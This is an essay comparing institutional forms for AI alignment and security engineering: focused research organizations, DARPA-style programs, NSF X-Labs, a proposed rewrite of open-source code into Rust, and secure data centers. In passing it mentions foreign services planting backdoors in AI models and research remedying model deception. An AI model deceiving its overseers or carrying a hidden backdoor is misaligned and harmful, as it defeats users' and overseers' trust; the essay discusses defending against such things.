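# Institutional forms for large engineering projects in AI alignment and security

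## What large safety engineering projects need from an institution

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers and users intend. AI security is the effort to protect those systems, and the software that the rest of society relies on, from theft and attack. Much of the work in both fields is research, where nobody can say in advance what the answer will look like, but some of it is engineering. People who want to rewrite millions of lines of insecure code, or harden a data center against foreign intelligence services, can describe the finished product quite well before they begin. Building it takes a large team that stays together for years, so it matters a great deal who employs the team, who funds it, who can change its plan, and who maintains the result.

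Large safety engineering projects have a goal definite enough for an outsider to check whether the team has reached it. They take a full-time team of tens of people, working for years, and others can use the output freely. When Marblestone and Gamick's nonprofit, Convergent Research, began setting up organizations for similar work in the sciences, it looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time employees could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million (*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, 2025). AI safety projects can run larger. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that launched in 2026, aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, expects full-scale data centers of the most secure kind to cost tens of billions of dollars.

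### Three example projects

**Making critical open-source code safe.** Anyone may read, copy and change open-source code, and companies and governments depend on it. A library's maintainers are often a handful of volunteers. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes rewriting 100 million lines of critical open-source code before 2030. It gives the example of Log4j, a small volunteer-run library in which a flaw exposed systems around the world in 2021.

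The proposal is mainly about memory safety. A program in the older languages C and C++ can write to memory it shouldn't. If it copies a 300-character name into a space meant for 200, the last 100 characters overwrite adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses those characters may take over the machine. IFP attributes around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to such errors. A memory-safe language prevents them. The compiler for Rust, which is about as fast as C, rejects code that breaks its rules on memory use and adds checks that halt the program if it tries to access memory outside an array, except in sections that the programmer has marked as unsafe. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, and that their density was a thousand times lower in Rust than in Android's C and C++. Google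 achieved this mostly by writing new code in Rust, so the figures are better evidence for the language than for rewriting old libraries in it.

Rust doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. The Linux distribution Ubuntu has replaced its basic commands with Rust versions, and auditors found 113 issues in them, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). None was a memory error, but one let the delete command bypass the safeguard against erasing the whole file system.

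Formal verification can exclude errors like that. An engineer writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the code meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof. A specification for the delete command might require that the command never remove the top directory while the safeguard is on. The proof doesn't cover requirements missing from the specification. Writing the proofs has also traditionally taken far more labor than writing the code.

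Rewriting code has become cheap, and the expensive part now is establishing that the new code does what the old code did and getting people to switch to it. In 2025 IFP estimated that rewriting one moderately sized C codebase would take several person-years of expert work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, to Rust from Zig, another low-level language. AI agents worked through 535,496 lines in about two days and then spent about 12 hours on about 1,600 compiler errors, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Willison (2026) puts the cost at around $165,000 at the model's list prices. But Bun had its own paid team, which wanted the change. A library with two tired volunteers and thin tests would be a harder case. When Google's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a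 C library for images, it found that the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

One such project is building a computing cluster that resists state-level attackers. A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, ranked levels of protection, with Security Level 5 (SL5) at the top. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as a security posture that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators could build such a facility today with proven technology if it only runs finished models. The design splits the system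 into strictly separate parts, joins them with hardware that passes data in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols. It also requires fixed software, few outside connections and little physical access. A cluster for training new models looks harder to secure because researchers constantly change its software.

**Testing alignment methods on frontier models.** Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. A training method that makes a small model honest may fail on a large one, so somebody has to apply it at scale, measure how much bad behavior remains and how much ability the model has lost, and compare the result with other methods. AI agents can now do part of this. In 2026 Anthropic had agents devise and test remedies for ten alignment failures. Their best remedy for deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from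 experienced researchers. Of the three examples, this one fits the definition least well because, although a team can say which tests a method must pass, passing them does not establish that the model is safe.

### Why universities and start-ups supply too little of this work

Most university grants pay one professor for one project. IFP's "X-Labs" proposal for a new kind of federal science funding cites the R01, the standard grant of the US National Institutes of Health, which provides around $600,000 a year for three to five years. Computer scientists get their funding elsewhere, but the R01 gives a sense of scale. A $50 million project over seven years spends about $7 million a year, as much as a dozen R01s, and all of it has to fund a single plan. IFP adds that leading investigators spend nearly half their time writing grant applications, and that reviewers favor proposals resembling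 past work.

Staffing is also difficult because university labs rely on graduate students and postdocs, who leave after a few years and need to publish papers in that time. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and a British public funder are paying for a three-year PhD project on automatically translating large C codebases to Rust, according to Slashdot's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (2026). A new translation technique makes a good thesis, but applying it to hundreds of libraries, repairing what breaks and answering maintainers' emails does not. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) describes the tools and datasets that fall into this gap as "neither profitable nor publishable".

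The "profitable" half of the phrase concerns start-ups. A start-up can hire the engineers, but it will struggle to charge for a safer open-source library, because the library is a public good, which many people can use without paying and without using it up. IFP estimates that securing 100 million lines of code would save about $2 billion. Those savings would be spread in small amounts across many organizations, each of which does best if somebody else pays. Large companies do rewrite code that they depend on heavily, as Google did with giflib, but the many small libraries that everybody uses a little are neglected.

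The secure cluster needs a different argument, since an operator could sell access to it. IFP points to harm that falls on people other than the developer. If a foreign intelligence service plants a backdoor in a model and saves it for wartime, the developer's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also loses ground to rivals that do not. The design and lessons of a first cluster would also help the whole industry, much as federal wind tunnels helped American aviation in the 1930s. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-scale science* makes the same comparison for another shared facility, a neutron source for fusion research.

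The argument is weakest for alignment testing. AI companies lose customers if their models deceive people, and they already do much of this testing. The argument is stronger for methods that would be useful only for far more capable models, and for test tools that would help a competitor as much as the company that built them.

Some funders have accepted the general case for independent full-time teams. In May 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $1.5 billion over ten years for such teams, with up to $50 million a year for each. The program only partly suits safety engineering. NSF wants platforms that private investors will take up, which are fairly different from free public tools, and none of the five topics it had named by December 2026 is AI security or alignment. IFP asked in 2026 for projects that industry has poor incentives to build, including secure clusters,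 formal verification and automated alignment work.

### Six jobs

An institution that takes on one of these projects needs to choose the aim, hire, fund the work to completion, change course when necessary, obtain both models and secure computing, and see that what it builds is adopted and maintained.

To set the project's aim, somebody must decide which libraries to rewrite first. A good candidate is used by many programs, has few maintainers, and has enough tests to reveal a faulty translation. The last two conditions are hard to meet together because neglected libraries tend to have poor tests.

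Hiring is hard because AI companies want the same engineers. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms but will not match the equity those companies offer, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Marblestone and Gamick report that their organizations still attract strong people and lose candidates mainly for some very highly paid positions. However, they created the organizations they are describing, which are mostly in the natural sciences, and AI salaries may draw away more candidates in AI safety.

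Funding has to last until the work is usable, since a half-built data center provides no protection. Marblestone and Gamick found it especially difficult to raise more money partway through a project, and now try to secure as much as possible at the start. But a funder who fully funds a project in advance loses a chance to stop it. Resolution's grant is a compromise, with a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

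Plans also go out of date. A team that budgeted in August 2025 for years of hand translation would have needed a new budget eleven months later, when Sumner published the Bun account. Convergent first copied the fixed numerical milestones of DARPA, the US military's research agency, then loosened them. Its projects now have a stable long-term goal and near-term targets that teams revise several times a year. It still uses some go/no-go milestones, which are results agreed in advance that determine whether a project continues.

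Access to models and secure computing matters most for alignment testing. Resolution expects that AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack strong security. Access can also matter for ordinary code. Sumner did much of the Bun rewrite with a model that Anthropic had not yet released, which he could use because Anthropic had bought Bun.

Once a tool works, the project's last job is to hand it over to the people who will use and maintain it, a step called transition. According to Botmonster Tech, Ubuntu's developers kept the old copy, move and delete commands for an extra release because the Rust versions still had open bugs. Any team that rewrites a library will face similar doubts from the people who decide whether to adopt it. After the switch, someone has to fix new flaws for as long as people use the code, so a project with a fixed end date needs to plan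 for transition early.

### Five institutional forms

Five kinds of institution could do these jobs. A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit start-up with a full-time team and a fixed lifespan, created to build one tool, dataset or platform as a public good. In a DARPA-style program, a program manager with wide discretion pays outside teams (performers) to reach a stated technical goal within a limited time. DARPA's own TRACTOR program, for example, funds research on translating C into Rust. A national laboratory is a lasting, government-funded research institution with its own staff and facilities. In a consortium, several organizations, often competitors, share the cost and direction of common work. Lab-internal teams are the safety and security teams employed by companies that build frontier models.

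| Form | Who decides | Who employs the team | Typical size and life | Who owns the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused research organization | Its chief executive and board, within a goal agreed with funders | The organization itself | 10–30 people; three to seven years | The nonprofit, which releases it or passes it to a lasting home |
| DARPA-style program | The program manager | The performers | Several teams at once; about three to five years | Usually the performers, with a license for the government |
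| National laboratory | The funding department and the laboratory's director | The laboratory, often through a contractor | Hundreds to thousands of people; decades | The government owns the facilities; it or the contractor holds rights in the results |
| Consortium | A board of member organizations | Mostly the members, plus a small central staff | Varies widely; as long as members pay | The members jointly, or everyone under an open license |
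| Lab-internal team | The company's executives | The company | A few people to hundreds; as long as the company wants it | The company, which chooses what to publish |

Some organizations don't fit a single form. The SL5 Task Force sits inside a nonprofit but is effectively a consortium. More than 50 participants from AI companies, government, data center operators and chip suppliers took part in its standard-setting, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Resolution is staffed and funded much like a focused research organization (FRO), but it pursues a portfolio of research bets rather than a single product and has no announced end date.

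### The limits of track records

It is hard to choose an institutional form by comparing results, because failures are much harder to find than successes. Companies drop projects without announcing it, and governments classify some of theirs. IFP supports its case for new science institutions with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, GNoME, which predicts crystals, and Evo 2, which analyzes genomes. This list omits comparable teams that spent as much and produced little. Two of the three successes also came from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, whose commercial incentives IFP criticizes in the same proposal. *When should an idea that smells like research be a startup* similarly objects to citing Genentech, OpenAI and DeepMind as proof that a research idea belongs in a company, since one can tell a plausible success story about almost any idea.

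Institutions of different forms also take on different problems. Convergent looks for bottlenecks that no existing type of organization could address. If a third of its projects succeeded, compared with two thirds for teams inside companies, the harder problems could explain the whole difference. Selection can also make a form look more effective than it is. Convergent and ARIA, a British research agency, chose five founding teams from nearly 100 applications, and people selected that way might have done well anywhere. Nobody can observe how another institution would have handled the same problem with the same people and money. FROs also have a short record. Convergent dates from 2021, and Sam Rodriques, who proposed the form with Marblestone, still calls it an experiment in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview by the Federation of American Scientists.

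Histories of single projects are still useful for showing how a particular arrangement produced a particular result, such as how a team broke up after its funder lost interest. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the rare case where two institutions pursued the same result at the same time, as the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera did in the late 1990s.

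## The case for focused research organizations

Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, two scientists who had built tools for studying the brain, proposed the focused research organization (FRO) in 2020. They wanted US federal agencies to fund it. In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, Correa (2026) recalls that the agencies were not ready and that philanthropists had to try the idea first. Tom Kalil, a former White House science official who later founded Renaissance Philanthropy, joined Marblestone and Rodriques in arguing for it in *Nature* in 2022. By then Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick had founded Convergent Research. Correa, who championed the original proposal, reports that Convergent has launched ten FROs with hundreds of millions of dollars in donations.

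An FRO employs one team to do one project. When the team finishes, the organization closes or hands its work to a lasting owner, so nobody has to invent a second project to keep the organization running. Convergent asks each team to plan from the start to hand its work to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. For a set of rewritten software libraries, the owner could be a foundation that pays maintainers, an agency that depends on the code, or a company that sells support for it.

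Marblestone and Gamick don't think most science needs focused research organizations (FROs). They look for missing tools that many other advances depend on, and estimate that 100 to 200 such gaps exist, far more than Convergent can fill. A few relate to AI safety. Convergent and the British agency ARIA invited proposals in areas including mathematics for safe AI, and one of the five teams they chose is working on hardware-enabled governance of AI. Convergent is also looking at how FROs could help with cybersecurity and with controlling AI systems.

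### What an FRO can afford

An FRO in the middle of Convergent's original ranges has 20 people for five years and $35 million, or $350,000 per person-year. The figure is about $670,000 for a small FRO with 10 people for three years and $20 million, and less than $240,000 for a large one with 30 people for seven years and $50 million. This money has to cover rent, equipment and computing as well as pay.

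An FRO can employ a good systems engineer and cover overheads for $350,000 a year. It can't match an AI company that offers a researcher, say, $1 million a year in salary and stock. Seven people at that rate would use up the middle-sized FRO's entire budget. FROs therefore suit projects that mostly need experienced software and security engineers, with perhaps a handful of AI specialists who accept lower pay because they care about the goal.

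Computing sets a harder limit. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, a thousand chips running all year cost $17.5 million, two and a half times the middle-sized FRO's annual budget. An FRO can pay to use finished models and run experiments on small ones, but it can't train anything close to a frontier model unless somebody donates the computing. An FRO testing alignment methods at full scale would therefore depend on an AI company or a government for computing, its main input.

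### Lessons from Convergent's first launches

Convergent moved away from fixed, DARPA-like milestones because its teams couldn't predict years in advance which intermediate results would matter. Start-up metrics didn't solve the problem, because a team that is still building a scientific instrument has no revenue or users to track. Marblestone and Gamick now recommend several layers of targets. The highest are the intended impact and the go/no-go points, which test whether the project's premise still holds. The middle targets are intermediate results that either build confidence or prompt a change of approach, and the lowest are quarterly tasks as small as hiring a lab manager.

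Adaptive milestones let a software team redirect its engineers when AI changes which part of the work is hardest. Suppose a team had promised its funder in 2025 that its engineers would translate two million lines of C by the end of 2026. Once AI agents could translate half a million lines in days, the team could have met that target with little effort while neglecting the tests, which had become the harder part of the work. With adaptive milestones, it could have moved its engineers to testing within a quarter.

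Flexible targets also make it easier for a failing team to carry on. Convergent tries to prevent this by sitting on each FRO's board and holding the team to its most important milestones. But it also helps teams argue for changing plans and acts as their intermediary with funders, and its own reputation depends on their success. Marblestone and Gamick say a go/no-go point can justify abandoning a project early, but they give no example of an FRO that ended that way. With only about ten launches, that may just mean Convergent chose well. A funder would still want someone outside Convergent to judge the go/no-go results.

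Convergent presses teams to work out the minimum funding they need, and prefers several donors to one, so that teams don't have to raise money partway through. Marblestone and Gamick would also like a way to give a team just enough money to attempt the first hard problems before anyone commits to a full-sized FRO. That would suit safety engineering, where a six-month trial on three or four real libraries could reveal most of the problems with a plan to rewrite hundreds.

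They have also learned that a working tool doesn't attract users by itself. Each FRO now recruits a committee of experts who advise it on spreading its results and introduce it to likely adopters. Some FROs find a partner that already has the audience they want. For example, [C]Worthy, which models how the ocean absorbs carbon, worked with the climate data nonprofit CarbonPlan to package and distribute its models. Convergent also advises founders to hire technical and operational leads from industry early, because scientists rarely learn in graduate school how to run a large project or release something imperfect.

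The results so far are promising, but most of the evidence comes from people who promote the form, and their accounts differ on important points. Parallel Squared Technology Institute, an FRO that measures the proteins in single cells, set out to make this 100 times cheaper and more accurate. Marblestone and Gamick report that it can now analyze more than 27 times as many samples together. Correa says the same work cut costs twenty-seven-fold. These claims aren't equivalent, because processing samples together saves time on the instrument, but a laboratory has other costs. EvE Bio, which maps how approved drugs act on human receptors, has released what Marblestone and Gamick call the largest *publicly available* dataset of its kind. Correa calls it the largest ever built, but supporting that claim would require knowing what drug companies keep private.

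Outsiders can check the datasets and software that FROs have released, but it is too early to judge whether FROs will bring about the kind of field-wide change that followed the Human Genome Project, as the founders of the form hope. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in late 2025 that the first wave of FROs was only then moving to permanent homes. Some others were still at an early stage, such as Dragonfly, which plans a telescope to map faint matter in the universe and had tested a prototype.

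### The Lean FRO

The Lean FRO, which works on mathematics, has the closest connection to AI security of any FRO. It develops Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs, in which a small piece of core software checks every step. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich started the FRO under Convergent, with money from donors including the Simons and Sloan foundations. They gave themselves five years to make Lean faster on large projects, easier to learn, better at filling in routine steps, and self-supporting.

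Volunteers had already built a large library of mathematics in the Lean language, but somebody had to keep speeding up the compiler, writing the documentation and fixing what each new release broke. Neither universities nor companies had much reason to pay for this unglamorous work. Marblestone and Gamick chose the field on what they call a hunch that better infrastructure for mathematics would help many other sciences, even though mathematicians mostly need only pen and paper.

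Lean then became much more important because AI developers began using it to check proofs written by language models. A model can write a convincing proof that contains a mistake, and an expert may need hours to find it. If the model writes the proof in Lean, the checker accepts or rejects it automatically. Developers can therefore generate thousands of attempts and train the model on those that pass, without human grading. Google DeepMind used Lean in the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The start-up Harmonic reached gold-medal standard in 2025 with Aristotle, which also works in Lean. Marblestone and Gamick count both results among the Lean FRO's achievements, along with Lean's adoption by several winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

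It is hard to say how much of this the FRO caused. Lean was ten years old when the FRO began, and DeepMind's result came only a year later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal standard in 2025 with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so Lean wasn't the only way to reach it. A more defensible claim is that the FRO kept Lean reliable and improving as many more people came to depend on it. This work matters for security too, because Lean can also verify proofs about software. Marblestone and Gamick expect AI-written proofs to make programs safer.

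Marblestone and Gamick use Lean's transition to illustrate what they call organic open-source dissemination, in which mathematicians adopt the language because they find it useful. This solves adoption, but it doesn't fund maintenance of the compiler after the original five years end in 2028. AI companies that rely on Lean have an interest in keeping it maintained, and a foundation they supported might be well placed to take over that work. However, this would also give a few large companies influence over a tool that mathematicians regard as common property.

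The Lean FRO had advantages that a new FRO can't count on. Its team included the tool's inventor, the tool already worked, and its users wanted it to improve. IFP cites the Lean FRO as a successful precedent for the Great Refactor, but a team rewriting other people's libraries would have to win over maintainers who hadn't asked for help. Rodriques co-founded IFP's other precedent, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science.

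### The Great Refactor

In their proposal for IFP, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry want an FRO to translate the 100 million lines into Rust for about $100 million. They have in mind software like Dnsmasq, which handles network addresses in most Linux distributions and many home routers. Dnsmasq had one main maintainer in 2017, when a set of memory errors in it allowed attackers to run their own code on affected devices.

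AI tools would translate each library, and the team would check that the new version behaves like the old one. IFP wants an automated system for these checks that goes further than ordinary tests and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it fails). Engineers would then review the output. The last step is adoption, and IFP's plan for it is more serious than those in most software proposals. The FRO would involve maintainers early, write migration tools for them, and lobby the people who decide what goes into Linux distributions.

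Bradley and Sastry considered a new DARPA project, a team inside government and a federally funded research center before settling on an FRO. They argue that an independent organization can attract better people, take private money, and change direction as AI improves. The last reason is the most persuasive, because an FRO's chief executive could move engineers from translation to testing without amending a government contract. The second is weaker. IFP wants companies to contribute 30–40% of the funding in return for early access to the secure libraries, but early access is hard to reconcile with a public good, and the companies would probably want a say in which libraries come first.

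IFP's budget covers five years and 43 posts:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including benefits and taxes | $13.98 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $2 million |
| Rent, legal costs, travel and other overheads | $1.65 million |
| AI services | $1 million |
| Outside attack testing and rewards for finding bugs | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$19.63 million** |

This comes to about $456,000 per person-year, more than at a typical FRO. The 15 Rust engineers who validate translations would earn $200,000 each, and the five AI engineers would earn between $350,000 and $500,000 each. These salaries are realistic for people who want to do this work, though the AI engineers could probably earn more elsewhere.

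Two budget items, AI services and human review, look too small for the stated goal. Willison's estimate for the Bun rewrite comes to about 31 cents a line. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million, but IFP allows $5 million for AI services over five years. The gap may close, because Bun isn't a typical C library and IFP expects the price of AI to keep falling quickly. For human review, fifteen engineers working for five years would each have to validate about 1.3 million lines a year, or 6,000 every working day, which is too fast to read code carefully. The plan works only if automated checks catch nearly every error and the engineers concentrate on the riskiest parts, so the validation system matters more to the project than the translator.

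The project would save more than it costs even if IFP's estimate of $2 billion in savings were much too high. IFP assumes that the average exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, and that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws. Its total implies about 74,000 memory errors in the 100 million lines, of which attackers would exploit about 370. If there were only a tenth as many errors, the project would still save twice what it cost. But nobody saves anything until users switch to the new versions. If savings rise in proportion to adoption, the project breaks even when 5% of the code's use has moved, and IFP warns that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software. IFP sets aside $2 million a year for grants to maintainers and $1.4 million a year for staff who help developers switch, together about 17% of the budget. It doesn't say who would pay maintainers after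 the fifth year.

The Bun and giflib rewrites have since strengthened the technical case. But cheap translation weakens the case for a large new organization, because a company that depends on a library can now afford to rewrite it alone. The remaining work for an FRO is testing poorly tested libraries and persuading people to use the rewrites, which money for AI doesn't solve. The Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, already does this on a smaller scale for selected internet software.

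IFP hoped for $50–75 million in federal money, tied to milestones, and suggested that DARPA or NSF could provide it. NSF has since launched its program for independent teams, but the Great Refactor would not easily fit the program's rules.

### NSF X-Labs

The program grew partly out of work at IFP, whose *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* called for 25 independent research organizations. It proposed award types including one for FRO-like projects and another for organizations, like Convergent, that create them. NSF kept the X-Labs name but simplified the scheme.

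NSF pays its X-Labs through "other transactions", flexible agreements that are neither ordinary grants nor standard government purchasing contracts. A team first receives up to $1.5 million for a planning stage called phase zero. Adam Russell, who runs the program, told Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding* that this phase lasts about nine months and gives teams time to work out what kind of organization they should be. Teams must also make some technical progress and take NSF "from disbelief to doubt", a standard Russell borrowed from DARPA. Each team submits small, medium and large budgets for the next stage, so NSF can see what extra money would buy.

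NSF then decides which teams continue. Those that do receive between $10 million and $50 million a year for two to three years, according to Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*, and can apply to renew. At the top of that range, a lab would spend in one year what Convergent's largest FROs were meant to spend in total. The program's $1.5 billion averages $150 million a year over a decade, enough for only three labs at the maximum. If NSF follows an early plan reported by AIP, the American Institute of Physics, it will end up with one or two labs for each topic. With five topics running at once, each lab would receive an average of $15–30 million a year.

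NSF has preserved the FRO's independence in its X-Labs, which must control their own hiring, spending, research direction and intellectual property, and should make decisions in days rather than weeks. A university can host a team during phase zero but can't keep a veto over it afterward. NSF also lets teams renegotiate milestones when technology changes, much as Convergent now does. However, it pays for a milestone only after the team completes it and NSF accepts the result. A new nonprofit would need reserves or a donor to pay its engineers in the meantime.

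NSF had announced no winning teams by early December 2026, the month R&D World expected phase zero to begin. It was still recruiting for its newest topic, the physical limits of computing, and had scheduled an introductory session for January 2027. Of the five topics, "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems" has the name closest to AI safety, but NSF introduced it in September as a call for work on AI for physical systems. The other four cover scientific instruments, quantum hardware, biological sequences and computing.

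In September, NSF asked the public to suggest further topics, so it could still add one on security. But a new topic wouldn't be enough for any of the three example projects. NSF excludes proposals that are mainly about building data centers or testbeds, which rules out a secure computing cluster and probably a shared facility for testing alignment methods. It also excludes technologies that already attract substantial private investment, as AI coding tools do. A proposal for The Great Refactor would therefore have to present the project as a new platform for proving that translated code is correct, with the rewriting of actual libraries as a demonstration.

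### The risks of government money

Scientists' main complaint about X-Labs is that their funding may come from cuts to other research. In June, van Deelen (2026) reported in *Eos* on a memo, obtained by *Science*, that cut the budget of one NSF unit for mathematics and physical science by 30% from the previous year's $260 million. The biology directorate lost $200 million. Unnamed sources told *Science* they suspected that NSF was freeing money for X-Labs. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told *Physics World* that the program was a "terrible idea" because the administration was cutting basic research to pay for an experiment.

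Correa rejects this, saying that the directorate that runs X-Labs is using its own budget and that the program takes only about 2% of NSF's research funding. The suspicions of anonymous sources don't disprove that. But van Deelen also reports that NSF's 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs, so something else within the agency probably lost money, even if it wasn't basic research. rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, which proposed 20 such labs, also would have paid for them by reallocating money from existing science budgets. An AI safety FRO funded by donors avoids this dispute, but one that seeks federal money should expect opposition from universities.

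Another objection is that people can get trapped in the institutions they work for. Correa mentions an essay in *Science* by Pierre Azoulay of MIT, who doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs. Responding to a *Science* essay on X-Labs, *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) makes the related argument that employees of a block-funded institute, unlike researchers with their own grants, can't leave a bad director and take their funding with them. This is a serious drawback for exploratory science, but it matters less for a project such as rewriting a hundred libraries, where the work would suffer if each engineer could leave with a share of the budget. A fixed end date also limits how long a bad director can do damage, although this protection would be lost in X-Labs that win repeated renewals.

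Political control is the more worrying risk for safety work. NSF's independence rules protect a lab from its parent university but not from NSF itself, which must approve changes in senior staff, decides whether each milestone has been met, and chooses which labs continue. The Trump administration has also shown that it will intervene in NSF. In April 2026 it dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the agency, and NSF still had no confirmed director in September. The White House, in *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), wants other agencies to fund mission-driven research organizations as well, which could bring in much more money under the same kind of oversight. That oversight might not affect a team rewriting image libraries, but a team that found serious flaws in an AI system the government had bought would need the same government to approve its next payment. Private money would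 reduce that dependence, but if it came from AI companies, the team might face the same problem with them.

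## The case for DARPA-style programs

A DARPA program manager can pay several teams to work on the same problem and move money between them as results come in. Donors who fund an FRO back one team and one approach, so they have little to show for the money if that approach fails. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) compares DARPA with ARPA-E, a younger agency that applies much the same methods to energy research. At the time, DARPA had nearly 100 program managers and about $3 billion a year, roughly ten times ARPA-E's budget.

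### How a program works

DARPA hires its program managers, many of them from universities and industry, for three to five years. Each one designs a program around a technical goal, chooses the teams, and can redirect or end their work. Because managers will soon leave, they have little reason to avoid risks to protect a career at the agency.

Managers test program ideas against the Heilmeier questions, which George Heilmeier drew up when he ran DARPA in the 1970s. The table applies them to HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Most of the answers come from *The HACMS program* (2017), a retrospective by its three managers, Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, so the answers are probably neater than the original pitch.

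| Heilmeier question | Answer for HACMS |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Build vehicle software that a remote attacker can't take over |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They patch flaws after somebody finds them, which is especially hard for software built into vehicles |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Researchers have proved a small operating-system kernel and a compiler correct, and proof tools are much faster |
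| Who cares? | The military, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices |
| What are the risks? | Verified software may run too slowly, and a proof fails if its assumptions are wrong |
| How much will it cost? | $18 million for the team working on aircraft |
| How long will it take? | Three phases of 18 months |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Professional hackers attack the vehicles after each phase |

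For safety engineering, the question about exams is the most useful, because the manager has to decide what would count as failure before anyone spends much money. The question is easy to answer for a drone but much harder for an alignment method.

DARPA then invites proposals, and the manager picks which teams to fund. The agency doesn't use peer review, because it worries that outside reviewers mark down the most original ideas. It often funds rival approaches to one problem, or brings together researchers who have never worked with each other. In a program on translating C, for example, one team might rely on language models and another on hand-written rules, and after a year the manager could compare them on the same twenty libraries. Funding both teams costs more than backing one, but it is sensible when nobody knows which approach will work.

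DARPA uses go/no-go reviews to decide which teams continue, though the National Academies note that this practice has varied by decade and by program. DARPA also funds projects one year at a time, whereas ARPA-E sets aside a project's full cost at the start because Congress might cut the agency's budget to nothing the next year. Setting aside the full cost gives teams more security but leaves less money to redirect if plans change.

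All this requires contracts that the agency can change or end. ARPA-E often uses cooperative agreements, which it can terminate early, and sometimes "other transactions", which NSF also uses for its X-Labs. Other transactions are harder to use for public goods because ARPA-E typically asks performers to pay at least half of a project's cost under them, compared with a minimum of 5–20% under a grant or cooperative agreement. A nonprofit that gives its tools away can't recover its half from later sales, as a company might. A safety program that copied ARPA-E's other transactions would need to waive this requirement.

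The last step is to hand the results to a user, and DARPA has an office that helps move them into military service. When a program ends, DARPA expects good teams to find other funders. The National Academies quote the statement that "DARPA is not in the business of sustaining the technology".

### Which problems the model suits

Pierre Azoulay, the MIT economist with doubts about government-funded independent labs, is more positive about DARPA's methods. In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), he, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue that the DARPA model suits research with a definite mission on young technologies, in fields where existing institutions leave good ideas unfunded or unconnected. They describe a technology's progress as an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and they think the model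 suits technologies in the first of these stages.

Most ARPA-E projects started between steps two and four on the nine-step scale that engineers use to rate how mature a technology is, roughly from a worked-out concept to a component that works in the laboratory. The National Academies cite work by Gustavo Manso, who argued that short-term targets and strict rules for ending projects work well for improving a known technology, while searching for new ones requires patience and tolerance of early failure.

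By this standard, a DARPA-style program suits only part of a project like the Great Refactor. Several teams could usefully compete to find a reliable way to check translations of poorly tested libraries. Once a method works, applying it to hundreds of libraries is more like construction than research, so a manager's freedom to start and stop projects adds less.

### What ARPA-E's managers did with their freedom

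ARPA-E has better data on this than DARPA because it asks outside experts to score every full proposal and then lets its managers, called program directors, disregard the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers proposals from 2009 to 2015. The directors picked about half of the funded projects despite low scores. They tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. On short-term measures, the funded projects with low scores did as well on average as those with high scores.

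The directors therefore funded more unusual projects with no visible downside. Goldstein and Kearney can't tell whether those projects led to breakthroughs, which would take much longer to appear. The paper discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

After choosing projects, the directors kept changing them. The National Academies found that at least 45% of projects gained or lost a milestone. The true share is probably higher, because the database didn't record changes to a milestone's target or due date. Every quarter, directors rated each project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover). Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 34% had improved to yellow or green by the next. Some had several red quarters in a row and still ran to full term, so a rule that ended every project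 after two red quarters would have stopped work that the directors rescued.

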